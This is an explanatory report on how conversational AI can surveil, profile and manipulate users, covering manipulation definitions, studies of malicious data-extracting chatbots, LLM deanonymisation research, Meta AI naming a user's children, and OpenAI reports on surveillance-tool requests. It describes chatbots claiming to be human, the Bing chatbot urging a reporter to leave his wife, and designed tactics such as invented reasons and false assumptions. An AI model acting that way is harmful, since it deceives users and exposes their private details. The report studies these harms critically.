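# Surveillance, Unfair Treatment and Manipulation by Conversational AI, and the Rules Against Them

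## What conversational AI is and how it can be turned against its users

Conversational AI is software that understands ordinary language and replies in it, by text or voice, over many turns. Most people know it as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, the assistant on a bank's website or the voice at a drive-through window. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an early chatbot, ELIZA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It followed a simple script, yet people formed a relationship with it so quickly that Weizenbaum was unsettled. Current systems generate a new answer each time and have far more users. ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, passed 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen.

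People tell conversational AI systems about their health, their money and their families. Whoever runs the system can use what they say to spy on them, treat some of them worse than others, or steer what they believe, buy and do. As of December 2026, the law covers some of these uses but barely addresses others.

### The parts of a chatbot

A language model produces the words. Engineers train it on vast amounts of human writing to predict the next word, then train it further to take one side of a dialogue. In *All Too Human?*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) contrast this with older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which mostly picked a fitting reply from a large stock of possible responses. Developers can change a language model's behaviour across all conversations at once, without reprogramming individual exchanges.

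A business that uses someone else's model usually customizes it through a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. A furniture shop's system prompt might give the chatbot a name, confine it to furniture and tell it to mention the shop's credit card. The provider is the company that makes the model or chatbot, and the operator ("deployer" in EU law) is the company that makes it available to people. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

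Many products also have a memory. The company stores past conversations, or notes on them, and gives the relevant parts to the model in later conversations. It can also use these records for other purposes. Claypool (2023) notes in *Chatbots Are Not People*, an earlier Public Citizen report, that the company behind Snapchat planned to refine its advertising using the billions of messages that users had sent to its My AI chatbot.

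The operator of a conversational AI system has its own aims. These often match the user's, since a shop does well when customers find a sofa they like, but they can also differ. For example, the head of Presto Voice, a company that sells drive-through chatbots, boasted that its system "upsells in every order".

### What conversation adds

A web form for travel insurance asks every customer the same questions, and customers can see what they enter. A chatbot doing the same job can choose each question based on earlier answers. It can also infer things the customer didn't mean to disclose, such as a pregnancy when someone mentions having to be home before the baby comes. It can tailor each reply to the person, reassuring a nervous customer or offering a discount to a hesitant one, and it can do all this with millions of people at the same time.

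Feeds and adverts have some of these capacities. A social media feed infers a good deal from clicks, but it mostly selects from existing posts, and an advert can't reply to the person reading it. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, compares the chatbot with a billboard and a used-car salesman. Their profit motive is plain and the customer can walk away, whereas a chatbot's pitch may be invisible, play on one person's fears and vanities, and sound like a friend talking. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) draws a similar contrast with search engines. A search engine returns a ranked list of competing sources for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot searches, filters and explains in one fluent answer, which the reader may also rely on the chatbot to judge.

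### Surveillance, unfair treatment and manipulation

Surveillance means collecting or analysing information about people to watch, identify, profile or influence them. Unfair treatment means worse answers, decisions or access for some people because of who they are or seem to be. Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or choices through communication, including by giving good reasons. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often without their noticing. A single chat log can be used for all of these. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI companions* lists surveillance, profiling, manipulation and discrimination by automated decisions among the ways companies and criminals can use personal data.

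Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find each criterion hard to apply. In one of their examples, a person tries to stop someone from boarding a plane by talking about recent plane crashes, all of them real. A rail company's booking chatbot could do the same to a customer choosing between the train and the plane.

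As Carroll and colleagues use the term, a system has an incentive to steer the customer if doing so raises its score in training. A company that rewarded its chatbot for ticket sales during training would create such an incentive. But systems do not always act on their incentives, and a model can also learn the tactic by imitating sales talk in its training text. The system would have intent if it reasoned or planned about how the crash stories would lead to a sale. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but if they leave it out of the definition, a stray remark about an air disaster may count as manipulation.

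Covertness is no easier to judge. The customer knows whose chatbot it is and can guess that the company prefers trains, but can't tell why the chatbot mentioned crashes, and it is unclear how much must stay hidden for the influence to count as covert. Harm is also hard to judge, because every statement was true and the customer may enjoy the journey. Showing harm would require working out what the customer would have chosen otherwise and whether that would have been better.

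Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and one who knows but does not accept it has been coerced. Some cases are still hard to classify. When a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise sharply, largely through inertia, and many people approve. Some researchers would treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it causes harm. That definition would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what students know. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition of manipulation.

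### Who causes the harm

A chatbot can be turned against its users by its provider, which decides what to train for and what to keep, or by the business that operates it. According to Reuters reporting cited by Claypool, Microsoft expected the more human responses of its Bing chatbot to bring in more users and therefore more advertisers. Among operators, a property company used a chatbot named Brenda to handle enquiries about thousands of homes across the United States. When customers asked whether Brenda was a machine, the reply was "I'm real!", and the company told the staff who supervised the chats never to say otherwise.

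Outsiders can do harm with a model they did not make. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked to the internet forum 4chan, someone built a chatbot on it that produced ethnic slurs and conspiracy theories. A state can run a chatbot to spread propaganda. It can also obtain the records of a company's chatbot.

Conversational AI may also manipulate users without anyone intending it to. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) traced deceptive and manipulative language to designers' mistakes in specifying what a system should do. This could happen through a common training method in which people rate a model's answers, a second system learns to predict their ratings, and engineers adjust the model to score well on the prediction. The method reinforces whatever raters approve of, whether or not it deserves their approval. Carroll and colleagues relay a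 suggestion that language models may sound authoritative even when wrong because a confident tone fooled the raters.

In February 2023 an early version of the Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft probably did not intend this. It called the problem "conversational drift" and limited the number of turns in a chat.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

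The best-known account of how a chatbot could deliberately manipulate people is *The Manipulation Problem*, by the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg (2023). It describes a four-step loop in which the system tries to influence a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg takes the model from control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heat up or down until the room reaches that temperature. In the manipulative version, the person takes the place of the house, the AI is the controller, and a sponsor or a government sets the target. The AI senses the person's reactions through their words, their tone of voice and perhaps a camera on their face.

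Rosenberg concedes that good salespeople already do this, but replies that software may read faint facial movements that people miss, and that a platform can record what works on each person, whether facts, emotional appeals or insecurities. Rosenberg calls such records "persuasion profiles" in a short article for CEPA, a policy institute. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) adds that the platform may know a customer's politics, hobbies and past reactions, while the customer learns nothing from the friendly face on the screen, which the platform can replace while keeping the profile.

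Rosenberg's proposed limits have become more detailed. The 2023 paper asked regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users to persuade them, for example by barring real-time tracking of emotional reactions. In a January 2026 essay, Rosenberg (2026) would forbid closed-loop persuasion towards anything the user did not explicitly ask for help with. Even on request, it would be lawful only in medicine, health and education, case by case and with the user's consent. Chatbots would have to disclose when they speak for a sponsor or, "even better", the law would ban conversational advertising altogether. The 2023 paper's reference list includes a patent application that Rosenberg filed in 2005 on methods for such advertising. In VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, Rosenberg calls for "smart, narrow restrictions" rather than "overly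 aggressive regulation".

The restrictions may not be narrow. A ban on reading faces and voices is easy to draft, but it would not cover a text chatbot, which can gauge a user's reactions from typed replies. A ban that covered typed replies would have to separate forbidden loops from permitted ones by their purpose, since a tutor who notices confusion and tries another explanation follows the same four steps. This raises the earlier problem of incentive and intent again. The argument is also a forecast from engineering principles. Its evidence that AI can be strategic is a DeepMind system that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, a very different task from changing someone's mind about a car or a political candidate. Estimates of the size of the effect have to come from controlled experiments on persuasion.

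### Public Citizen's case against human-like design

Rosenberg's concern is what the system does with a person's reactions. Public Citizen objects to how the system presents itself. Claypool argues in the 2023 report that companies are building "counterfeit people", and that the danger remains even when everyone knows the thing is a machine. In an experiment from 2000, participants used a computer and then rated it. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer were significantly kinder than those who used another machine or paper, and afterwards they firmly denied believing that computers have feelings. If people respond this way against their own stated beliefs, a disclosure rule will not be enough. (Such a rule is a legal duty to tell people something; California has had one for bots in commerce and election campaigns since 2019.)

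The report lists the features that invite the response, including the word "I", an "um" before an answer, a voice with an age and an accent, emojis, opinions and personal anecdotes. Designers can remove all of them. Claypool accepts some human-like design, such as a satnav's spoken voice, which is low-risk because it makes the device more useful and misleads hardly anyone. High-risk features add little usefulness but suggest qualities that the machine lacks. The report's ten proposals include a ban on counterfeit humans in commercial transactions, limits on avatars and first-person pronouns, and repeated reminders instead of a single notice.

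Public Citizen's model state law, printed in Claypool's 2026 report, is narrower. It would keep human-like features away from minors. It defines these features as impersonating a real person, trying to build an emotional relationship, or behaving in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the AI is conveying humanity, sentience, emotions or desires. Ordinary politeness and neutral offers of further help do not count.

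A human manner does not reliably make people credit a chatbot with a mind. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment in several countries that varied how human a chatbot seemed. People who got the most human-like version rated it as more "humanlike" than people who got the least human-like one, but they did not rate it significantly higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. In Egypt, India and Japan, the difference in "humanlike" ratings was not significant either. However, the 2000 experiment showed that ratings and behaviour can differ. Removing the human manner may be harder than Claypool implies. Akbulut and colleagues point out that designers choose the name and the voice, but that much of the rest comes from training on text that people wrote about their own lives.

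### The case for leaving conversation alone

Many who build or study these systems start from their benefits. Ordinary language is the one interface that almost everyone has already learned. It spares people menus, forms and code, and by voice it works for someone whose hands or eyes are busy. Even Public Citizen grants that the benefits could be tremendous. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe assistants that serve as tutors, planners and research helpers, and say that natural language and personalisation could make them especially helpful. They add that the same features expose people to inappropriate influence, and they call for robust safeguards. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could also protect users, both as a backstop against manipulation and by helping those who know far less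 than the other side, as when a tenant faces a landlord's lawyer. An agent would do either job poorly if it could not adapt to its user.

On this view, the law should target wrongful conduct rather than the chatbot interface, and much of that law already exists. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a program tells the lie, and rules against discrimination and misuse of data still apply when a chatbot is involved. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, warned companies in 2023 that the agency often brings cases over designs that trick people into harmful choices. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model whether or not Florida wins. Even campaigners for new rules build on existing law. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law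 from a US privacy group and its allies, describes itself as a complement to existing law on deceptive practices, product liability, negligence and false advertising.

Chatbots also raise a free-speech concern. Megan Iorio of EPIC told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that chatbots supply information and viewpoints, and that people in government will want to control which ones the public gets. She rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is protected speech and the view that none of it is. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that lawmakers regulate design features, not content.

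Existing law still has gaps. Atleson acknowledged in his warning that many serious concerns about these systems lie outside the commission's authority. Violations can also be hard to prove. Courts often ask how a message would strike a reasonable person, and the legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues summarise, argues that this test fails when a company aims a message at a particular person at a particular time of day. A company that generates a different experience for every customer may be unable to monitor every version, or to recover the one a court wants to see.

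## Chatbots built to draw out personal information

Anyone can make a chatbot by writing a system prompt for an existing language model, and several websites will host the result. OpenAI's GPT Store holds more than 3 million versions of ChatGPT made by outsiders. A scammer could publish a chatbot that helps people look for jobs while steadily collecting their details. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots of this kind and tested them on 502 people in a randomised trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

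### Four ways of asking

The team made 12 chatbots by combining each of three freely available models (a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from the French company Mistral) with each of four system prompts. Each participant talked to one chatbot, chosen at random, about whatever they liked. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. They knew they were talking to an AI, but they thought the researchers only wanted their impressions of it. Afterwards the team explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

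The benign chatbot ran on the model's default prompt and just chatted. The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details throughout, such as where the user lived and then which area of the city. The help-first chatbot answered the user's request before asking for personal details, so someone who wanted a reading list got the list and then a personal question. The sympathetic chatbot, which the paper calls "reciprocal", also helped before asking, but it comforted users too, told them short stories about other people's experiences, accepted their feelings without judgement and assured them of confidentiality. It relied on reciprocity, people's tendency to respond to one personal disclosure with another.

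The researchers measured how much people revealed by running every conversation through NuExtract, a language model built to extract facts from text. It searched for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Each conversation's score was the number of items found, so a hobby counted as much as an illness. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with the software's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). People revealed their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health conditions and income less often.

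### More answers or truer answers

The benign chatbots collected almost no personal information, and all three malicious designs collected significantly more. The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, followed by the sympathetic chatbot.

The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, as does King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). The sympathetic chatbot did not collect the most details, so the claim rests on the quality of the answers and on how little people suspected. Participants said they gave more false and incomplete information to the direct and help-first chatbots. They reported no more faking with the sympathetic chatbot than with the benign one, and they trusted the two equally.

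Zhan and colleagues could check some of this against the basic facts that Prolific holds about its members. They sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. The information was false in 40 of the 41 checkable cases in the first group and accurate in 17 of the 20 in the second. Of the 40 confirmed fakers, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a help-first one, four to a sympathetic one and three to a benign one. The team did not count true details, so the direct chatbot may still have collected more of them. But a fraudster who can't tell true answers from false ones may prefer fewer answers that are mostly true.

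The three malicious designs asked for personal data about equally often, which suggests that the difference lay in how they asked. When one participant wanted advice on changing jobs and mentioned awkward relations with colleagues, the help-first chatbot asked for a name and an age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the request to return to the topic. People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots and a fifth of those with help-first ones. One felt "interrogated", and others gave made-up names or would say only that they came from Europe. The sympathetic chatbot's questions followed from what the user had just said, and participants rated them as relevant and as justified as the benign chatbot's. A few found its stories about other people "inauthentic", and one objected that it was "just an AI" and had no need to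 know.

The team had expected the help-first chatbot to collect the most data, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. It did no better than the direct chatbot, perhaps partly because the models tend to be helpful anyway. The direct chatbot answered the user's request before asking for data in 54.1% of cases, without being told to.

### The comparison with a web form

To compare chatbots with an ordinary form, the researchers recruited 50 more people and offered them an optional form before a promised chat, saying that the answers would make the chat more personal. Only 12 (24%) entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. By comparison, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) told the help-first chatbot something personal, and 40 of 43 (93%) told the sympathetic one. These were the study's two most successful chatbots, both built on the large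 Llama model.

The chatbots also drew out a different kind of answer than the form did. Three people used the form's open field, and one wrote "I like country music". When a participant asked the sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The participant said that they were 16 when they met, that they would marry at the beach in August, and that the participant's mother was still against the match.

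The gap between 24% and more than 90% probably overstates the advantage of conversation. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas someone paid to hold a conversation has to say something. The researchers also removed 30 people from the main trial for barely interacting with their chatbot, who may have been the most guarded, but kept everyone who skipped the form. Still, people paid to talk to the benign chatbot revealed very little, so most of the effect must come from asking for personal information. That low baseline also inflates King's College London's figure of "up to 12.5 times more" information, because even a small amount of disclosure would be a large multiple of it.

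The participants were experienced, paid research volunteers, and each had one short chat on a university's website. They may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied to the chatbot about facts that Prolific had already made available to the researchers, which suggests that they treated it as a stranger. Trust in the university also can't explain differences between randomly assigned groups, though it could have raised disclosure in all of them. A single session can't show whether people grow warier or more open over weeks.

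The models were small even at the time of the trial, and they are now old. The large Llama model collected significantly more data than the other two, partly by asking several questions at once. The Mistral model often asked for data in the first two or three exchanges, then stopped and behaved like an ordinary assistant. A newer model that follows its instructions for longer would presumably collect more, unless it refused the task. The built-in safeguards of all three models did not prevent this use.

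### Going after a particular fact

These chatbots collected whatever people offered and kept the same manner throughout, but a thief may need something specific, such as a phone number. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University built a chatbot that seeks one chosen kind of information and changes tactics as it goes. Before each reply, a language model estimates from the conversation how willing the user is to share and how precise the user's answers are. The software then picks one of four tactics: moving gradually from a harmless topic to the private one, stating a false assumption for the user to correct, mentioning what other people do, or inventing a reason for needing the information. If the draft reply seems too intrusive, the software rewrites it. The design implements Rosenberg's feedback loop using only the user's typed words.

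The researchers tested it in November 2024 on 84 people in China, mostly university students with technical backgrounds. Each held nine chats in Chinese about study, work or daily life. Some got the adaptive chatbot, while others got a version that always used the same tactic or one that chose tactics at random. A baseline version had the same hidden goal and the same rewriting step but none of the tactics. Each version came in a targeted form, which sought one kind of information, and an untargeted form, which sought any personal information. There were 14 groups of about six people.

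The versions that used tactics obtained the kind of information sought in 61.7% of targeted conversations, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. This roughly threefold difference is the paper's headline increase of 205.4%. The adaptive version succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, slightly more than double the baseline, but for this comparison the paper gives the baseline as 32.7% and does not explain the change. The version that invented reasons every time succeeded in 63.3%, so the evidence that adapting works better than plain deception is a difference of 10 percentage points between very small groups.

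The results for sensitive information are more worrying. When the chatbot tried to get details that people use to prove who they are, it got some in 43.7% of conversations, while the untargeted chatbots got none. One student who was struggling to revise for exams gave a phone number to receive study reminders, a service the chatbot had made up. Another participant refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot went back to helping with the task.

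Zhang and colleagues conclude from participants' comments and their ratings of trust, satisfaction and effort that users failed to notice the manipulation. People rated the adaptive version as more trustworthy than the baseline in the untargeted chats, and not significantly less trustworthy in the targeted ones. Many thought the questions were there to improve the advice, and one found the chatbot so enthusiastic that it was hard to refuse.

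The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. Given the London results, this is a serious gap, because a tactic that produces more answers may also produce more false ones. The paper also claims that the method works equally well with small models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies in every condition. Only the steps behind the scenes used different models, so the experiment can't show that a small model could carry on the conversation by itself.

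### Meta AI and a mother's video

A chatbot can also bring out personal information about someone without questioning them. In early September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted an Instagram video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. The girl's face was visible, but Robins had not given her name, and said no earlier post on the account had made the children's names public. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that the video also appeared on Facebook, where Meta's built-in chatbot offered Robins the ready-made question "Who's the child passenger?"

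Robins clicked on the suggested question, and the chatbot named both daughters. It had apparently matched her page with years of posts by other people, largely relatives. It then suggested asking how old the girls were, and answered using birthday posts and birth announcements, including a grandmother's post about a newborn. In a video, Robins said the chatbot had also started "pinpointing" her location. Meta said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem behind the suggested questions, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026).

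Screenshots document this one family's experience, but no one has shown how often it happened. The grandparents had shared the facts willingly, a few at a time over several years. The chatbot gathered them into a profile of two children and prompted a user to ask for it. Meta did not set out to trick anyone into revealing information, which the experimental chatbots were designed to do. The main US law on children's online privacy would not fit this case well, because it deals with information that services collect from children, and here adults had posted it. The London participants likewise told their chatbots about friends and relatives who had no say. Meta's newer assistant, Muse, maps its users' contacts, including people who do not use it, according to internal instructions described in Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

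### Checks, limits and warnings

Neither research team tested a defence, but their results suggest where the proposed ones would work. Zhan and colleagues want platforms such as the GPT Store to audit the chatbots that outsiders publish. Platforms are well placed to do this because they can read each chatbot's system prompt and see whether the chatbot sends data to an outside company, which the GPT Store allows. However, the paper cites earlier research in which OpenAI struggled to enforce its own privacy rules there. Audits would make the crudest schemes harder, but they would miss a chatbot on its maker's own website. The smaller models in the trial took up less than 20 gigabytes, so their owner needs no platform to run them. Audits of outsiders' chatbots would also not have covered Meta AI, which is the platform's own product.

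Another approach is to limit what a chatbot may ask for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. That rule would stop a chatbot from asking for a name and age in reply to a question about changing jobs. It would be harder to apply to the sympathetic chatbot, whose questions seemed relevant to the people answering them. Bans on asking for particular items, such as passwords and identity numbers, are easier to enforce and would protect the information most dangerous to reveal. But they would not cover age, hobbies and country, which people gave away most, or the chatbot that makes a false assumption instead of asking a question.

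Existing law on deception may cover more cases than a list of forbidden questions would. A chatbot deceives users if it promises confidentiality but passes their answers to a stranger, or if it offers reminders it can't send. For Meta AI, removing a suggested question about a child helps, but the more useful limit would be for the chatbot to decline to answer that question even when someone types it.

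Warnings may not be enough to stop people from answering, because many people in the London trial already felt the chatbot was asking for too much and answered anyway. Telling them that they were talking to an AI would have added nothing, because they knew. Suspicion did lead some of them to answer vaguely or make things up. A warning might make people equally cautious with a sympathetic chatbot, which does not arouse suspicion by itself. Zhang and colleagues propose an alert that appears when a chatbot keeps asking for information the task does not require. A dishonest operator would not install one, so it would have to come from the platform, the browser or the phone. The participant who protected the work password did so without an alert, by following a rule learned beforehand, and so had no decision to make during the chat.

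Software on the user's own device could also remove personal details before a message is sent. Detection has improved enough to make this plausible. In the London trial, NuExtract agreed with the human coder far better than Microsoft's older Presidio tool did (a kappa of 0.82 versus 0.32). But finding names and addresses is not enough. Zhan and colleagues had planned to publish their conversations with such details removed, and participants had consented. They dropped the plan because a few dates and career moves mentioned in passing could be enough to identify someone by searching LinkedIn.

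## Identifying and monitoring people from what they write online

The people in the London trial chose to talk to a chatbot, but the language model inside a chatbot can also draw conclusions about people who have never used one, by reading their forum posts, reviews and arguments about films. Governments and companies have collected this kind of text for years, but their software mostly searched it for particular words. Police could find every post containing "protest" and still miss one that read "see you in the square on Saturday, bring water". To learn much about any one writer, someone had to read the posts themselves, whereas a language model can read the posts of thousands of people at once.

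### Guessing age, place and income

In an early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight kinds of personal facts, including age, income, occupation and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In the paper's opening example, a user complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

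The researchers made the answer key by reading the profiles and recording what they could work out. The 85% therefore measures agreement with a careful human reader, not with checked facts. The models' advantage over human readers was that they cost about a hundredth as much and took 1/240 of the time. Commercial software that removes personal details from text did not stop the models from working out such details, because it left in regional slang and context.

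### From an account to a name

Deanonymisation means linking an account to the person behind it. It takes two steps: building a profile of the writer, such as a middle-aged nurse in Melbourne, and matching that profile to a known individual. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested both steps together in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They cite an older finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. People who post under invented names have relied on it being too much work to collect such details and check them against many candidates.

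So that they could check the results, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had identified themselves by linking to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the team removed names, links and usernames that would have made the search trivial. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, then searched the web for the person. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These figures add up to 337, not 338.) Each search cost between $1 and $4.

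The agent gave 251 names, of which 226 were right, so its precision (the share of names given that are right) was 90%. It could have found 338 people, so its recall (the share of those people it correctly identified) was 67%. Each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. A system that answers only when it is very sure will usually have higher precision and lower recall. Which measure matters more depends on the use. An advertiser can tolerate some wrong matches, but a stranger whom the police wrongly link to a dissident's account may be seriously harmed.

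The Hacker News users had published their names, so the team also tested its agent on people who had not. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had released transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. The company had removed some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and it named 11 of them. In two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the named scientist's profile. The researchers judged the other nine names correct, but nobody has confirmed them.

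Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles in their study were much easier to identify than most accounts without a real name. People who link a forum account to their CV are evidently not hiding their identity, and they may write more freely about their jobs and home towns. The editing also left in employers, interests and the names of people they knew. Recall was lower on two smaller sets of Reddit users, at 25% to 52%. For ethical reasons, the team did not try to unmask Hacker News or Reddit users who had kept their names private, so the success rate against careful users is unknown.

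### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The web-searching agent depended on commercial search engines, which made it hard to tell how much the language model contributed. The researchers so built a second system that works in four stages to compare accounts with a fixed list of candidates. In an invented example, a forum user has written hundreds of posts, mostly about football, but over the years has mentioned night shifts on a ward, a move from Leeds to Cork and an elderly greyhound.

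In the extract stage, a language model reads the posts, discards the generic ones and writes a short profile of the details that could help identify the author. In the search stage, software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest. This can connect "night shifts on a ward" with "staff nurse", though the phrases share no words.

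The search produces a shortlist of similar people, and the right person is often not ranked first. In the reason stage, a language model compares the details and picks the most likely candidate or none. It would rule out a nurse in Cork who has never lived in England. In the calibrate stage, the system gives each match a confidence score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and it gives no name for matches that score below it. Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall.

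The team tested this system on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. This time it started from a known person and looked for their account, as a suspicious employer might. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the system found the right account for 45.1% of people. Without the reason stage, in which a model reads and compares the candidates, it found 4.4%. An older method, adapted from one that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, found 0.1%. Most of the gain at that precision therefore came from the reason stage. Letting the model reason for longer raised the share of people found from 36% to 45.1%, so newer models that reason better will probably find more.

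Adding many more candidates made people only somewhat harder to identify. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers project about 45% for a million, though this extrapolates well beyond their data.

How much a person writes matters more. In another test, the team split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions between two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An account used for a single embarrassing question is therefore much safer than one used for years. Starting again under a new name may not help much. When the researchers split users' comments into two sets separated by a year, the system linked about a third of the users at 99% precision.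 Someone trying to disappear might change their habits, though, which these users had no reason to do.

### When few of the people are in the database

In all these tests of the four-stage system, everyone the researchers searched for was on the list, which is rarely true of real searches. If police compare 1,000 anonymous accounts with a database of one city's residents, most of the accounts may belong to people who live elsewhere. The system should give no name for those accounts, but it will sometimes name the wrong person.

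The following numbers are invented. Suppose a system correctly names 60% of the people who are in the database, gives a wrong name for another 5% of them, and gives a name for 5% of the people who are not in it. The police use it to search for the people who post from 1,000 accounts.

| Authors who are in the database | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 92% |
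| 100 | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% |

The system is equally good in every row, and its recall is always 60%. But there are fewer correct names to set against the same 50 mistakes. In the last row, police who acted on every name would be wrong about eight or nine times in ten. Lermen and colleagues express the relationship as a formula:

Precision = (π × T) / (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × N)

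Here π is the share of the people searched for who are in the database. The system gives the correct name for a fraction T of those in the database (60% in the example) and a wrong name for a fraction F (5%). It also names someone for a fraction N of the people who are not in the database (5%).

The system's operator can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that one version of their system could keep 90% precision and still identify about 9% of the people searched for who are in the database, even if only one in 10,000 are. By their formula, the system could then give a name for only about one in a million of the people who are not in the database. They tested 5,000 such people, too few to tell an error rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. If the rate were one in 10,000, more than nine in ten of the names would be wrong.

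The researchers also argue that their results on wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, even if recall does not, because they see no reason why a cautious system would guess wrongly more often. That may be true, but precision would still fall if the system found fewer careful users and made the same number of mistakes. A stalker interested in one person can check a match by hand, but a government acting on a list of thousands might not check at all.

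### Monitoring plans in banned ChatGPT accounts

Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use deanonymisation against dissidents, journalists and activists. OpenAI has published some evidence that people apparently working for one government want tools to monitor such groups.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours and produced sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool would search posts on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that reports had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests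 in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also had it draft comments about dissidents that would have suited a covert influence campaign, and translate and analyse screenshots. Some of the screenshots announced protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes more cases. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define this category. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of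 the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

OpenAI banned the accounts but could not verify most of what their users had written. It does not know whether the Qianyue tool worked as described, or whether any Chinese government body used that tool, the probe or the travel model. The user behind the travel model asked only for a proposal, so OpenAI could not tell which technology the model would have used. A sales pitch is also poor evidence of what a product can do. OpenAI uses hedges such as "apparently" and "likely" when it links the users to the Chinese government.

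OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and it presents them as part of the argument for "democratic AI" it has made to the US government. It acknowledges that the cases are a limited snapshot and that the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. The reports are therefore better evidence of what some people wanted to build than of what China has built.

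They also show that a ban can achieve little. The code for the Qianyue tool mostly referred to a small version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run. The ban took away help with writing and debugging, but the tool did not appear to depend on ChatGPT.

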